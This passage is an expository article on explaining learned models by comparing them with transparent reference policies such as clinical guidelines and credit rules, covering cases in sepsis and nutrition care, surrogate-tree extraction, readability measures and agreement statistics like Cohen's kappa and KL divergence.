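# Explaining learned models by comparing their decisions with those of transparent policies

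## What the comparison is and what it is meant to explain

To explain the decisions of a model that learned its behaviour from data, an analyst can compare them with those of a transparent policy, which is a simpler rule that people can read, such as a clinical guideline or a credit score. The analyst runs both on the same cases. If they reach the same decision, the rule offers a reason for it. A person who follows the model when it disagrees with the rule does so without that reason. Researchers in interpretability, reinforcement learning, medical statistics and cognitive science have each worked on parts of this approach but have not agreed on a name for it.

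### A case from intensive care

Septic shock is a dangerous fall in blood pressure that follows an infection. Doctors treat it first with norepinephrine, a drug that narrows the blood vessels, and may then add a second drug, vasopressin. When to add it is an open question. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a model to make this choice by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns which actions bring the highest total reward over time. The reward combined survival in hospital with changes in blood pressure, blood lactate, organ function and norepinephrine dose. For each hour of a patient's stay, the model takes in 14 measurements and outputs whether to start vasopressin.

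The team derived the model from the records of 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals and then ran it on the records of 10,217 patients elsewhere in the United States. The model recommended vasopressin for 87% of them, at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute (µg/kg/min). The clinicians who treated these patients gave vasopressin to 31%, starting it at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.37 µg/kg/min.

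Some hospitals have a written rule for the same decision. In the registry study *Hemodynamic effects of adjunct arginine vasopressin to norepinephrine in septic shock*, the coordinating centre sent every participating hospital a guideline to start vasopressin once the norepinephrine dose exceeds 0.25 µg/kg/min.

Suppose a patient is four hours into septic shock, on norepinephrine at 0.20 µg/kg/min, and the model recommends vasopressin. Under the guideline, her doctor would wait because the dose has not passed 0.25 µg/kg/min. I invented the patient because Kalimouttou and colleagues compared their model with clinicians, never with this guideline, and a median does not show what the model would recommend for any one person. But the doctor's position is realistic enough. She can explain the guideline's advice in a sentence but cannot do the same for the model's.

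### Terms and procedure

A *policy* is any mapping from inputs to decisions or, in reinforcement learning, from states to actions. A *learned model* is a system that gets its decision rule from data, in a form that a person cannot read directly. A *transparent policy* is one that a person can read and apply by hand to a given input.

The 0.25 rule meets that last definition, but many official guidelines, as written, do not. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) suggest adding vasopressin for patients on "escalating doses of norepinephrine" and give no number, so two careful doctors could treat the patient at 0.20 differently. The 2021 edition came closer by noting that some clinicians start vasopressin when norepinephrine is between 0.25 and 0.5 µg/kg/min, according to Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) in *ABC’S of AI*. Someone still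 has to pick a figure from that range before the guideline gives a decision for every patient, and the choice affects how often the model appears to depart from the guideline.

The *reference policy* is the transparent policy that the analyst sets beside the learned model. Write $f$ for the model, $\pi_0$ for the reference policy and $x_1,\dots,x_n$ for the inputs. The *agreement rate* is the share of inputs on which the two make the same decision:

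$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i)=\pi_0(x_i)\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the two decisions match and 0 otherwise. The *disagreement region* is the set of inputs on which the two decisions differ, $\{x : f(x)\neq\pi_0(x)\}$.

In a simplified example, the model recommends vasopressin at every norepinephrine dose of 0.20 or more, and the reference policy recommends it at every dose above 0.25. Over six hours, a patient's dose rises through 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.22, 0.28 and 0.35. The two policies agree in the first two hours, when neither recommends vasopressin, and in the last two, when both do, so the agreement rate is four in six, or 67%. The disagreement region runs from 0.20 to 0.25, inclusive. The real model uses many variables besides dose, so its disagreement region would have a much less regular shape.

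The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a reference policy.
2. Run the learned model and the reference policy on the same inputs.
3. Measure the difference between their decisions.
4. Describe where the difference lies.

Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022) state these steps in general mathematical form in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*. An analyst supplies a model, a reference model that represents expected behaviour, a measure of deviation between their outputs, and a set of inputs, then searches that set for the input with the largest deviation. The fourth step belongs in the procedure because Wei and colleagues care as much about which inputs produce the largest deviation as about its size. They warn that a large deviation is grounds for further investigation but not proof of danger, since one model may have caught a useful pattern that the other lacks.

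The choice of what to count as one input can greatly change the measured agreement. Kalimouttou and colleagues found 2,362 patients for whom the model recommended vasopressin at some point and the clinicians also gave it at some point. The model and clinicians agree on all of them when counted by patient, but on only 338, or 14%, when counted by the hour in which treatment began.

### Three questions

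People who want a learned model explained may want to know what it does, why it does it, or whether to follow it. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, give grounds for treating these as separate questions. They argue that a reason becomes an explanation only for a particular person with a particular purpose. Someone who asks why a car is red might want to hear about wavelengths of light in a physics lesson, but about the dealership's stock when a friend arrives in a car of an unlikely colour. On their account, a reason must be relevant to the purpose of the question, let the hearer act in a more informed way, and be at least approximately true. If a bank tells an applicant that "the algorithm" returned a no, the reply is true but doesn't help the applicant decide what to do next.

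The comparison directly describes what the model does. In the stylised example, "the same as the guideline, except that it also calls for vasopressin at doses from 0.20 to 0.25" is a complete description of the model. A doctor who knows the guideline can use this description to predict the model's next recommendation, and anyone can test it on new cases.

Comparing a model's decisions with those of a transparent policy gives only weak evidence of why the model makes them. Two policies can reach the same decision for different reasons. A model that was never given the norepinephrine dose might still match the 0.25 rule on most patients, because it tracked an organ-failure score that tends to rise with the dose. Disagreement does not establish the cause either. Murray and colleagues point out that the vasopressin model lost 20 points of reward for a death and gained one for a fall in norepinephrine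 dose, and that these small gains, repeated hour after hour, could add up to more than the penalty for a death. Vasopressin tends to reduce the need for norepinephrine, so the model may start it early because early treatment saves lives or because early treatment earns points, and comparing decisions would not show which.

The comparison partly answers whether a doctor should follow the model. Where the model and guideline agree, the doctor can rely on whatever evidence supports the guideline. Where they disagree, the comparison identifies a decision that needs its own evidence, but it does not show which is right. According to *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), much of the work on reinforcement learning for treatment takes a clinician's departure from the learned policy as a sign of clinician error. The paper instead proposes treating overrides as corrections from which the model should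 learn, but disagreement alone does not favour either interpretation.

Outcomes can help to decide, within limits. Kalimouttou and colleagues found lower odds of death in hospital when treatment matched the model's recommendation (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). They used past records, however, and the patients whose care matched may have differed in other ways too. They calculated that an unrecorded factor could explain the whole association if it was linked to both matching and death with risk ratios of a little over 1.45. The records did not include the source of infection or how soon doctors controlled it. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) uses a similar regression of outcomes on disagreement between policy and clinician. It presents the results as evidence of clinical alignment and states that they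 are not evidence that a policy is optimal. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical-care physician Natalie Achamallah cautioned that the vasopressin study does not show reinforcement learning to be better than clinicians at these decisions.

A randomized trial gets closer to what the doctor needs. The *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial describes a study in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho that compares starting vasopressin at a low threshold (0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine or its equivalent in other drugs) with starting it at a high one (0.4). Both arms are transparent policies, and the main outcome is death within 28 days. Fewer deaths with the lower threshold would support starting early, and so would count in the model's favour for the patient at 0.20.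 That result would not show whether the model does better than a fixed low threshold, which a nurse could apply from memory.

### Where the idea comes from

One source of the comparison is the effort in the 1990s to make neural networks readable. In 1996 Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published TREPAN, an algorithm that fits a decision tree to a trained network. TREPAN queries the network and grows a tree that predicts the network's answers instead of the correct labels in the data. Where too few real examples reach a branch, it generates artificial inputs and has the network label them. Craven and Shavlik scored the tree partly on fidelity, another name for the agreement rate, which is the share of test cases on which the tree and network give the same answer. A readable policy fitted to a learned model in this way is a *surrogate*, whereas the vasopressin guideline existed independently of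 any model. Researchers later applied the same method to reinforcement learning, distilling a trained agent's policy into a tree.

The other source is research on how people explain things to each other. In 2019 the computer scientist Tim Miller brought findings from the social sciences to the attention of AI researchers. One was that people tend to explain why an event happened instead of another event they had expected, called the contrast or foil. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, draw two points from Miller's account. Contrastive explanations can be shorter than complete ones because they leave out what the listener already knows, and they make sense only if the event and its foil have a good deal in common. A reference policy that rarely agrees with the model is therefore a poor foil, because the list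 of exceptions becomes as long as a full description of the model.

Narayanan and colleagues turn the idea into a definition. For an agent with policy $\pi$ and a contrast policy $\pi_c$ that the user already knows, the contrastive explanation in state $S$ is

$$e(S)=\begin{cases}\pi(S) & \text{if } \pi(S)\neq\pi_c(S)\\ \text{“same as contrast”} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A user study then tested whether showing people only where two policies differ helps them predict an agent's moves. Participants memorised a simple policy for moving through a maze: go up in one half, go down in the other, and stay put if something blocks the way. They then used a small decision tree to predict the moves of a second agent. Some trees were complete, giving that agent's move in every state, and others were contrastive, giving its move only where it departed from the memorised policy. Accuracy did not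 differ significantly in any condition, and the contrastive trees never made people significantly faster. People answered faster with the complete tree when both trees were large or when the complete tree was smaller. When the contrastive tree was smaller, response times did not differ significantly.

This result counts against the argument from human habit, although it comes from an easy setting. The largest trees had ten leaves, and the researchers expect contrast to become relatively more useful once a complete description is too big to follow. The participants had also learned their contrast policy only minutes earlier. A doctor who has worked with a guideline for years may find it much easier to keep in mind, and the experiment did not test anyone with that familiarity.

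### Feature attribution and the reference policy of fine-tuning

A more familiar way to explain a learned model is feature attribution, which gives each input variable a number for its influence on the output. Kalimouttou and colleagues used a common variant, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), and found that the four most influential variables in their model were the time since the onset of shock, the organ-failure score, the norepinephrine dose and blood lactate. A doctor can learn from that ranking that dose matters, but not at what dose the model starts vasopressin or for which patients it would depart from her hospital's rule. SHAP also makes a kind of comparison, because the numbers for one patient add up to the difference between the model's output for that patient and its average output, but that average is not a policy anyone uses to treat patients.

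The phrase "reference policy" also has an established meaning in the training of language models, and it is a different one. When developers fine-tune a language model by reinforcement learning, they commonly adjust the policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

where $r$ scores the response $y$ to a prompt $x$, KL measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is usually a copy of the same language model from before this stage of training. The formula has the ingredients of the four steps, a model, a reference and a measure of deviation, but its purpose is to keep training from pulling the model too far from where it started. The reference is itself a large neural network that nobody can read. A finding that the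 new model agrees with the old one on 95% of prompts would show that little had changed, and would give a user no reason for any of those answers.

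## Choosing the transparent policy

For a readable reference, an analyst can use a rule that people already follow, a readable model that experts have checked, a written description of what the user does by habit, or a surrogate fitted to the learned model. Wei and colleagues, who search for the input with the largest deviation, also sort reference models by origin, which determines what a disagreement means.

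### Where a reference can come from

Medicine has many rules that a person can apply by hand. The CHADS2 score, for example, estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two points for a previous stroke. The score becomes a policy only when someone attaches a decision to it, such as prescribing a blood thinner at two points or more. Newer scores have largely replaced CHADS2, so an analyst who used it today would measure how the model departs from an older standard of care.

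A lender that approves every applicant above a certain credit score also has a simple policy, but only part of it is transparent. Commercial scoring companies keep their exact formulas secret, so an applicant can check her score against the cut-off but cannot calculate the score herself.

Comparing a learned model with an established rule shows where the model departs from known practice. Where the two agree, the evidence for the rule also supports the model's decision, as with the vasopressin guideline.

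Where no established rule exists, researchers can train a readable model on outcomes and ask experts to correct it. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a case in 2015 in which a program trained on hospital records produced a rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, but it arose because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. Doctors could catch the problem because they could read the rule. If a black box agrees with a readable model that experts have checked, its decisions match a policy they approved. This is weaker support than a trial, since the two models often learn from the same records and may share an error that the experts missed.

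The user's own habits are also a natural reference, because each disagreement then marks a decision she would not have made, but few people have written their habits down. In *DeepEN*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reinforcement-learning model to manage tube feeding in intensive care. To compare it with the clinicians' usual behaviour, they trained a neural network to imitate the clinicians' recorded doses. The network's estimated results came very close to the clinicians' own, but the network is not transparent. An analyst who wants a transparent version of a habit has to fit a small tree to past decisions or ask clinicians to state their rule, though the rule they state may differ from what they do.

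An analyst fits a surrogate to the learned model, so it needs no guideline, expert or habit. When the two disagree, the surrogate has failed to imitate the model, which does not show whether the model departs from accepted care. Suppose a model starts vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose that falls smoothly as blood lactate rises. A small decision tree can only approximate that sloping boundary with steps, so it will disagree with the model in the gaps between the steps and the slope. Allowing more steps shrinks the gaps, although the model has not changed. Agreement helps to describe what the model does, but it adds no evidence that the decision is a good one, because the surrogate is built only to copy the model.

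### Turning a written guideline into a policy

Tan and colleagues' study shows how much judgement goes into an independent reference. Their model learned from the records of 11,378 patients at a Boston hospital. Every four hours, it chooses one of four levels for each of calories, protein and water. For comparison, the team wrote a policy based on the 2021 guidelines of the American Society for Parenteral and Enteral Nutrition (ASPEN), a professional body for clinical nutrition. The rules use body-mass index (BMI), which is weight divided by the square of height.

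| Component | Coded rule |
|---|---|
| Calories | 25 kcal per kg of body weight per day for a BMI below 30, 22 for a BMI of 30 to 50, and 11 above 50; only 70% of these amounts in the first three days of feeding |
| Protein, days 1–4 in intensive care | 0.8 g per kg per day on days 1 and 2, then 1.0 g on days 3 and 4 |
| Protein, later days | 1.2 g per kg for a BMI below 30; 2 g per kg of ideal weight for a BMI of 30 to 40, and 2.5 g above 40; 2 g per kg for burns and 2.5 g for continuous dialysis, whatever the BMI |
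| Water | 1.5 ml per kcal |

A nurse could apply most of this policy with a calculator. Tan and colleagues adapted it from ASPEN's guideline, lowering the early protein targets in line with more recent papers and adding the 70% rule to imitate the common practice of underfeeding at first. The calorie rule counts days from the start of feeding and the protein rule counts them from admission, so the two counts differ for a patient whose feeding starts late. Two protein rules with different targets apply to a patient with burns who is also on dialysis, and the written policy does not state which takes precedence.

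The coders also had to fit daily targets to the model's four levels. For a patient with a BMI below 30, the full target of 25 kcal/kg per day is 4.17 kcal/kg every four hours. The highest calorie level starts at 4.13, so the policy chooses it by a small margin. A target of 24 would have put the same patient one level lower. The boundaries between levels come from the spread of doses in the Boston records, not from the guideline.

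Another difficulty is that the coded policy needs a patient's height to calculate BMI and ideal weight, while the model's 102 inputs include weight but not height. The model must therefore give the same dose to two patients who differ only in height, even when the policy gives them different doses. Some such disagreements would remain however well the model had learned.

The calorie figures for the two heavier groups may also be swapped. In their 2016 guideline, ASPEN and the Society of Critical Care Medicine recommended 11 to 14 kcal per kilogram of actual weight a day for a BMI of 30 to 50, and 22 to 25 kcal per kilogram of ideal weight above 50. A 100-kilogram patient with a BMI of 35 should therefore receive 1,100 to 1,400 kcal a day, but the coded policy gives her 2,200 after the first three days. Compared with that policy, a model that gave her 1,300 would appear to depart from the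 guideline even though it followed it.

Tan and colleagues estimated that 18.8% of patients would die in hospital under their model, 22.8% under the clinicians, 25.2% under the coded guideline and 28.7% under random doses. They got these figures by matching each policy's predicted reward to death rates in past records, and no patient received the model's doses. They suggest that the clinicians did better than the guideline because clinicians adapted to each patient's changing condition, but faults in the guideline's coding could also have contributed. The team compared each policy's doses with the clinicians' doses, but did not measure how often the model and the coded guideline agreed.

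### Extracting a surrogate

Surrogate extraction replaces this interpretive work with a fitting procedure. A clear historical example is the method that Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, developed for decision trees. It needs only the ability to run the learned model on chosen inputs:

1. Fit a probability distribution to the training inputs, so that a program can generate new inputs that resemble them.
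2. Start with a tree that has a single leaf. Generate inputs and label each with the model's answer.
3. Find the feature and threshold that best separate the answers, and split the leaf there. Generate more inputs that satisfy all the conditions leading to each new leaf, label them, and keep splitting the most promising leaf until the tree reaches a chosen size.
4. Run the tree and the model on real inputs held back from training, and calculate the tree's fidelity.

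The third step needs a measure of how mixed the answers are. For a region $C$ of the input space, the method uses

$$H(C)=\Pr[C]\left(1-\sum_{y}\Pr[f(x)=y\mid C]^2\right)$$

where $f$ is the learned model and $y$ ranges over its possible answers. The value is zero when the model gives the same answer everywhere in the region. The gain from a split is the region's value minus the values of the two parts. Say the region is the whole input space and the model answers yes on 40% of it, so that $H=1-0.4^2-0.6^2=0.48$. A split into equal halves, one with 80% yes and the other with none, leaves $0.5\times 0.32+0=0.16$. The gain is 0.32.

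Like TREPAN, the method generates inputs because the real ones become too few as the tree grows. One of Bastani and colleagues' test models was trained on 404 patients to predict diabetes risk from 384 features. A tree with 31 nodes has 16 leaves, so each leaf would receive about 25 real patients on average. The method generated 1,000 inputs to choose each split. Born-again trees, another early technique, also used generated inputs but discarded those that did not reach the branch being grown, which left few for the deeper parts of the tree.

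The extra inputs improved fidelity in all 12 comparisons with CART, a standard tree-growing algorithm. For classification, the team measured fidelity with F1, which rises towards 1 as the tree misses fewer of the model's positive cases and labels fewer other cases positive. The tree for a random forest trained on prostate-cancer data scored 0.900, compared with 0.818 for CART. In the other comparisons the improvement was often small, such as 0.957 compared with 0.945 on breast-cancer data.

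Different surrogates can match the same model with high fidelity. The team extracted ten trees from the same diabetes model and checked how many of the corresponding nodes used the same test. On average, 52% matched with 2,000 generated inputs per split, and 67% matched with 20,000. Two analysts could therefore give a doctor noticeably different rules for one model. The rules can also be faithful to the model but wrong about the patients. The diabetes model had an F1 score of only 0.24 against the patients' true outcomes, and a perfect surrogate would have reproduced all its mistakes.

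An analyst can also choose which of the model's decisions the surrogate should copy most carefully. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) fits a simple policy, such as a linear one, to a trained reinforcement-learning agent. The objective rewards similarity to the agent everywhere, but gives extra weight to decisions where one action is much better than the others. The intended application is financial trading, where buying or not buying makes little difference at most moments but a great deal when prices jump. The remaining disagreements will tend to occur where the choice matters least to the agent's returns, so counting them all equally would understate how well the surrogate copies the decisions that matter most.

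### What makes a policy transparent

A decision tree can still be hard to read. *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (Zhang, 2025) sets a strict standard for the rules firms use to decide which customers should receive a promotion. The logic must be easy to follow, the stated rule must be the whole rule, and a sales representative must be able to say it in conversation. Zhang therefore considers rules that fit in one sentence, with at most five conditions joined by "and", "or" or "either but not both". An example is a rule that sends a coupon to customers who live in Chicago and have bought nothing for thirty days.

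The conditions must also be readable. "Send a coupon to anyone whose predicted extra spending justifies the cost" is short, but it fails Zhang's test if the prediction comes from a black box. To keep conditions plain, Zhang divides quantities such as past November sales into zero, low and high. This loses detail, and someone also has to choose where "high" begins.

Length is harder to judge, because a person can use a policy without reading all of it. In 2018, the computer scientist Zachary Lipton distinguished the effort of working out one decision from the effort of reading the entire policy. A tree ten questions deep can have 1,024 leaves, yet each decision takes at most ten answers. A doctor with one patient needs only the path that applies to that patient, but an auditor who wants to find every case where the tree and the learned model differ needs the whole tree.

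The direct way to test either kind of effort is to ask people. Bastani and colleagues asked 46 graduate students, who found the extracted trees at least as easy to use as other readable models. Such studies are expensive, and their results may not carry over to other users. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) propose computer measurements instead. They use the time a program takes to choose an action as a proxy for the effort of one decision, and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy.

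To compare policies fairly, Kohler and colleagues first rewrite each one as plain Python that performs one operation after another, a step they call unfolding. Without unfolding, a small tree and a large one got almost the same readability score because software libraries hid most of the computation, whereas people in user studies found trees of different sizes unequally readable. With unfolding, and about 40,000 policies distilled from trained agents, they report conclusions similar to those of user studies. They found that no type of policy offered the best balance of readability and performance on every task.

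These measurements work better for ranking policies than for deciding whether a person can use them. For example, one unfolded policy for driving a simulated car up a hill multiplies position and speed by coefficients such as 0.969 and −30.830, calculates three totals and picks the action with the largest. A computer does this almost instantly, but a person could do it with a calculator and still have little idea why the car should accelerate. Run time and file size don't depend on whether the inputs mean anything to the reader.

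### What transparency costs

Zhang measured the cost in money, using an experiment in which a retailer of household goods mailed a $10 coupon to a random half of 176,961 households before December 2003. Because the recipients were chosen at random, Zhang could estimate what other mailing policies would have earned, assuming a profit margin of 45% and a mailing cost of 37 cents. Zhang trained the policies on data from 80% of the households and tested them on the rest.

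| Mailing policy | Estimated profit per customer |
|---|---|
| Deep neural network | $3.03 |
| Three-condition rule learned directly from the data | $2.80 |
| Causal forest (another black box) | $2.78 |
| Three-condition rule fitted to the neural network | $2.59 |
| Coupon for everyone | $2.42 |

The directly learned rule mails customers who bought a lot at Christmas in the past two years but did not spend heavily in spring. It also mails those who spent little during the previous year's holiday promotion. It earned 23 cents (7.5%) less per customer than the network. Zhang lists standard errors of around 25 cents, so the true difference could be close to zero or about twice as large.

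Zhang also argues mathematically for learning a rule directly. The direct method looks for the most profitable rule of a given length, and no rule of that length fitted to a black box can beat the best one on the same data. A rule that imitates the network may also copy its errors. The argument does not guarantee a better result on new customers, and Zhang's search added one condition at a time, which can miss the best combination. The experiment gives the argument only modest support. The gap between the two rules was 21 cents, and the imitating rule was at a disadvantage because Zhang trained its network on half of the training data and fitted the rule on the other half, while the direct rule could use all of it.

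Selbæk and Hammer (2026) make a broader comparison in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. They trained four types of black box on 13 real datasets, with 20 random splits of each into training and test data. On the eight datasets with a yes-or-no outcome, they scored predictions by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. The black boxes averaged 0.917. An additive model, which sums the values of a separate curve for each feature, scored 0.900 when fitted directly to the outcomes. Additive models built from explanations of the black boxes scored between 0.845 and 0.895.

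As in Zhang's results, the black box did best, followed by the readable model fitted to outcomes and then the models derived from the black box. But the best derived model was only 0.005 behind the one fitted to outcomes, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. The 0.917 is also an average over four types of black box, so the additive model might trail the best black box for each dataset by more. An additive model is not always easy to use, either. For example, one of the datasets has 57 features, and few people would add up 57 readings by hand.

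For a firm willing to replace its black box, both studies favour learning the readable policy from outcomes. That policy may not explain a black box the firm keeps, because two policies can perform almost equally well while making different decisions. Zhang's network and the directly learned rule would each mail coupons to about 18% of customers. They agree on 75.9% of all customers, mostly people whom neither would mail. But of the 29,488 customers that the network selects, the rule selects only 9,997. If the firm followed the network, the rule would therefore fail to explain about two-thirds of the coupons it sent.

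## Measuring how far the model departs

The agreement rate alone can make a rule look like a much better explanation than it is, as Zhang's coupon policies show. Other measures correct some of the agreement rate's faults but have faults of their own.

### Agreement and chance

Suppose a lender runs a learned model and a readable credit policy on 1,000 loan applications. The two disagree on 100, and each approves 50 that the other rejects. The table compares a strict lender, where the model and the policy each approve 700 applications, with a generous one, where each approves 900.

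| | Strict lender | Generous lender |
|---|---|---|
| Both policies approve | 650 | 850 |
| Only the model approves | 50 | 50 |
| Only the reference approves | 50 | 50 |
| Both refuse | 250 | 50 |
| Agreement rate | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 58% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.76 | 0.44 |

At the generous lender, a policy of approving everyone would also agree with the model 90% of the time. A high agreement rate may therefore show only that the model makes the same decision for most applicants.

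Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the agreement rate, and $p_e$ is the agreement rate expected if each policy approved the same number of applications at random. At the strict lender, random approvals would coincide on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of applications and random refusals on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. That makes $p_e$ 0.58 and kappa (0.90 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.76. At the generous lender, $p_e$ is 0.82 and kappa is about 0.44. The policy that approves everyone has a kappa of zero.

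Kappa's weakness is that it depends heavily on the mix of decisions. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, show this with two examiners who checked the left eyes of 60 dogs to judge whether each dog should breed. The examiners agreed on 53 eyes (88%), but kappa was only 0.18 because almost all their answers were yes. When the team altered the data to split the 53 agreements almost evenly between yes and no, kappa rose to 0.77, although the number of disagreements had not changed. Similarly, if a lender began to attract stronger applicants, kappa could fall even though its two policies disagreed as often as before.

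Statisticians have proposed several alternatives to kappa. One, the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, is $2p_o-1$. It is 0.80 for both lenders, so it loses the information that kappa added. Another, AC1, depends less on how common each answer is, according to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*. It is about 0.83 for the strict lender and 0.88 for the generous one, which reverses kappa's ranking.

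It is more useful to measure agreement separately for each decision, which Kowalska and colleagues recommend reporting alongside kappa. With $d$ for the number of applications that both policies refuse, and $b$ and $c$ for the two kinds of disagreement, agreement on refusals is

$$\frac{2d}{2d+b+c}$$

This gives 83% at the strict lender and 50% at the generous one. Since the model and the reference policy refuse the same number of people, these are also the shares of the model's refusals that the reference policy would have made. At the generous lender, the credit policy therefore leaves half of the model's refusals unexplained.

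The analyst should also report the direction of the disagreements. Suppose the strict lender's reference policy still approves 700 people, and the model approves all of them and 100 more. Agreement stays at 90% and kappa falls only from 0.76 to 0.74. But the lender now makes 100 more loans than it would under the reference policy, whereas before the model and the policy approved the same number.

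### Distance between scores

Many policies calculate a score before they make a decision, such as the probability that an applicant will repay. With $f(x)$ and $f_0(x)$ now standing for the scores of the model and the reference, a simple measure is the average deviation:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|f(x_i)-f_0(x_i)\right|$$

Scores carry more detail than decisions, but the size of the difference between two scores does not alone determine whether the decisions differ. If the lender approves everyone with a score of at least 0.50, scores of 0.49 and 0.51 lead to opposite decisions, while scores of 0.55 and 0.99 both lead to approval.

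An analyst can work out when an approximation's errors are too small to change which action it chooses. Suppose a policy scores each possible action and takes the highest, and the approximation gets every score right to within $e$. The approximation's highest score may be too high by $e$ and its runner-up too low by $e$, so its choice is certain to match the policy's only if the gap between those two scores exceeds $2e$. *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?* (2026) applies this test to neural networks and approximations fitted to them. Across three tasks, 80% to 96% of inputs passed, and the network and its approximation chose the same action on all of them. They agreed on 79% to 83% of the inputs that failed.

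The measured distance also depends on the scale. Repayment probabilities of 0.980 and 0.999 differ by 0.019, as do 0.500 and 0.519. But in the first pair the estimated risk of default falls from 2% to 0.1%, which could matter a great deal to a lender pricing a loan. In log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the repayment probability to the default probability, the first pair differs by about 3.0 and the second by less than 0.1. If the reference policy gives points, such as a credit score of 680, someone must convert them to probabilities before subtracting.

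### Differences between action probabilities

Some learned policies, especially in reinforcement learning, output a probability for each action. A common way to compare two sets of probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which also appears in the fine-tuning formula for language models. For one input $x$ it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}$$

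where $\pi(a\mid x)$ is the probability that the learned policy takes action $a$ and $\pi_0(a\mid x)$ is the reference policy's probability. The sum is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. It is infinite if the learned policy gives any weight to an action that the reference never takes, because the fraction then has a zero underneath.

This is a serious problem with transparent policies, since most of them allow exactly one action for each input. For example, a patient may be on norepinephrine at 0.10 µg/kg/min, well below the guideline's threshold of 0.25 for adding vasopressin. If a learned policy would wait with probability 99% and start vasopressin with probability 1%, it almost always does what the guideline recommends, yet the divergence is infinite. Fine-tuning mostly avoids the problem because a language model normally gives at least a tiny probability to every possible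 next word.

One remedy is to assume that the reference occasionally takes the other action. The divergence is about 0.036 (using natural logarithms) if the reference starts vasopressin once in 10,000 times, and 0.082 if it does so once in a million times. The analyst's arbitrary choice of rate has more than doubled the result. Swapping the two policies in the formula gives a finite 0.010 here, but this version becomes infinite when the model never takes the action that the reference always takes. A safer choice is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. It always lies between 0 and 1, and for this patient it is 0.01.

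### Weighting by what is at stake

None of these measures distinguishes a disagreement over a $500 loan from one over a $500,000 loan. An analyst can attach a cost $c(x)$ to each disagreement and take the average:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}c(x_i)\,\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i)\neq\pi_0(x_i)\right]$$

In this formula $f(x_i)$ is again the model's decision. *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (2024) takes a related approach to pairs of predictors that are about equally accurate but lead to different best actions. Its definition of disagreement includes a loss function, which assigns a loss to each action under each outcome, and a margin that excludes trivial differences.

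The estimated cost of a departure often depends on which policy's predictions the analyst uses. Suppose a loan earns $1,000 if the borrower repays and loses $6,000 if she defaults. The model estimates her risk of default at 5%, so approval is worth 0.95 × $1,000 − 0.05 × $6,000 = $650 on average. The reference policy estimates the risk at 20%, which gives approval an expected loss of $400. If the analyst uses the model's probabilities, its departures from the reference will always look profitable. Past repayment records can help show which predictions are more accurate, but mainly for people who received loans.

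### Why averages miss rare inputs

All the averages above depend on the inputs used to compute them. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 loan applicants are self-employed, and the model and the reference disagree on half of those 200 but agree on everyone else. Agreement is then 90%. If the lender opens a branch where 60% of applicants are self-employed, agreement there will be 70%, even though neither policy has changed.

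Rare inputs have almost no effect on the agreement rate. If one kind of application makes up 1 in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. If one appears and the policies disagree on it, the agreement rate falls by 0.1 percentage points. Even if the policies agree on all 1,000 randomly chosen applications, they could still disagree on up to about 3 in every 1,000 future ones, at 95% confidence.

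An average can still support a guarantee about typical performance. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) studies how to check that an updated model is no worse than the old one. If two models disagree on 1% of inputs, their error rates can differ by at most one percentage point, because they are right or wrong together on the other 99%. The disagreement rate can be measured without knowing any correct answers, and in tests on 785 pairs of models it was enough to approve 56% of the harmless updates. The same arithmetic applies to a model and a guideline, but it limits only the difference in their overall error rates, so a model could stay within the limit while failing badly on one unusual group of patients.

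### Searching for the largest deviation

Wei and colleagues replace the average with a maximum:

$$\max_{x\in\mathcal{C}} D\left(f(x),f_0(x)\right)$$

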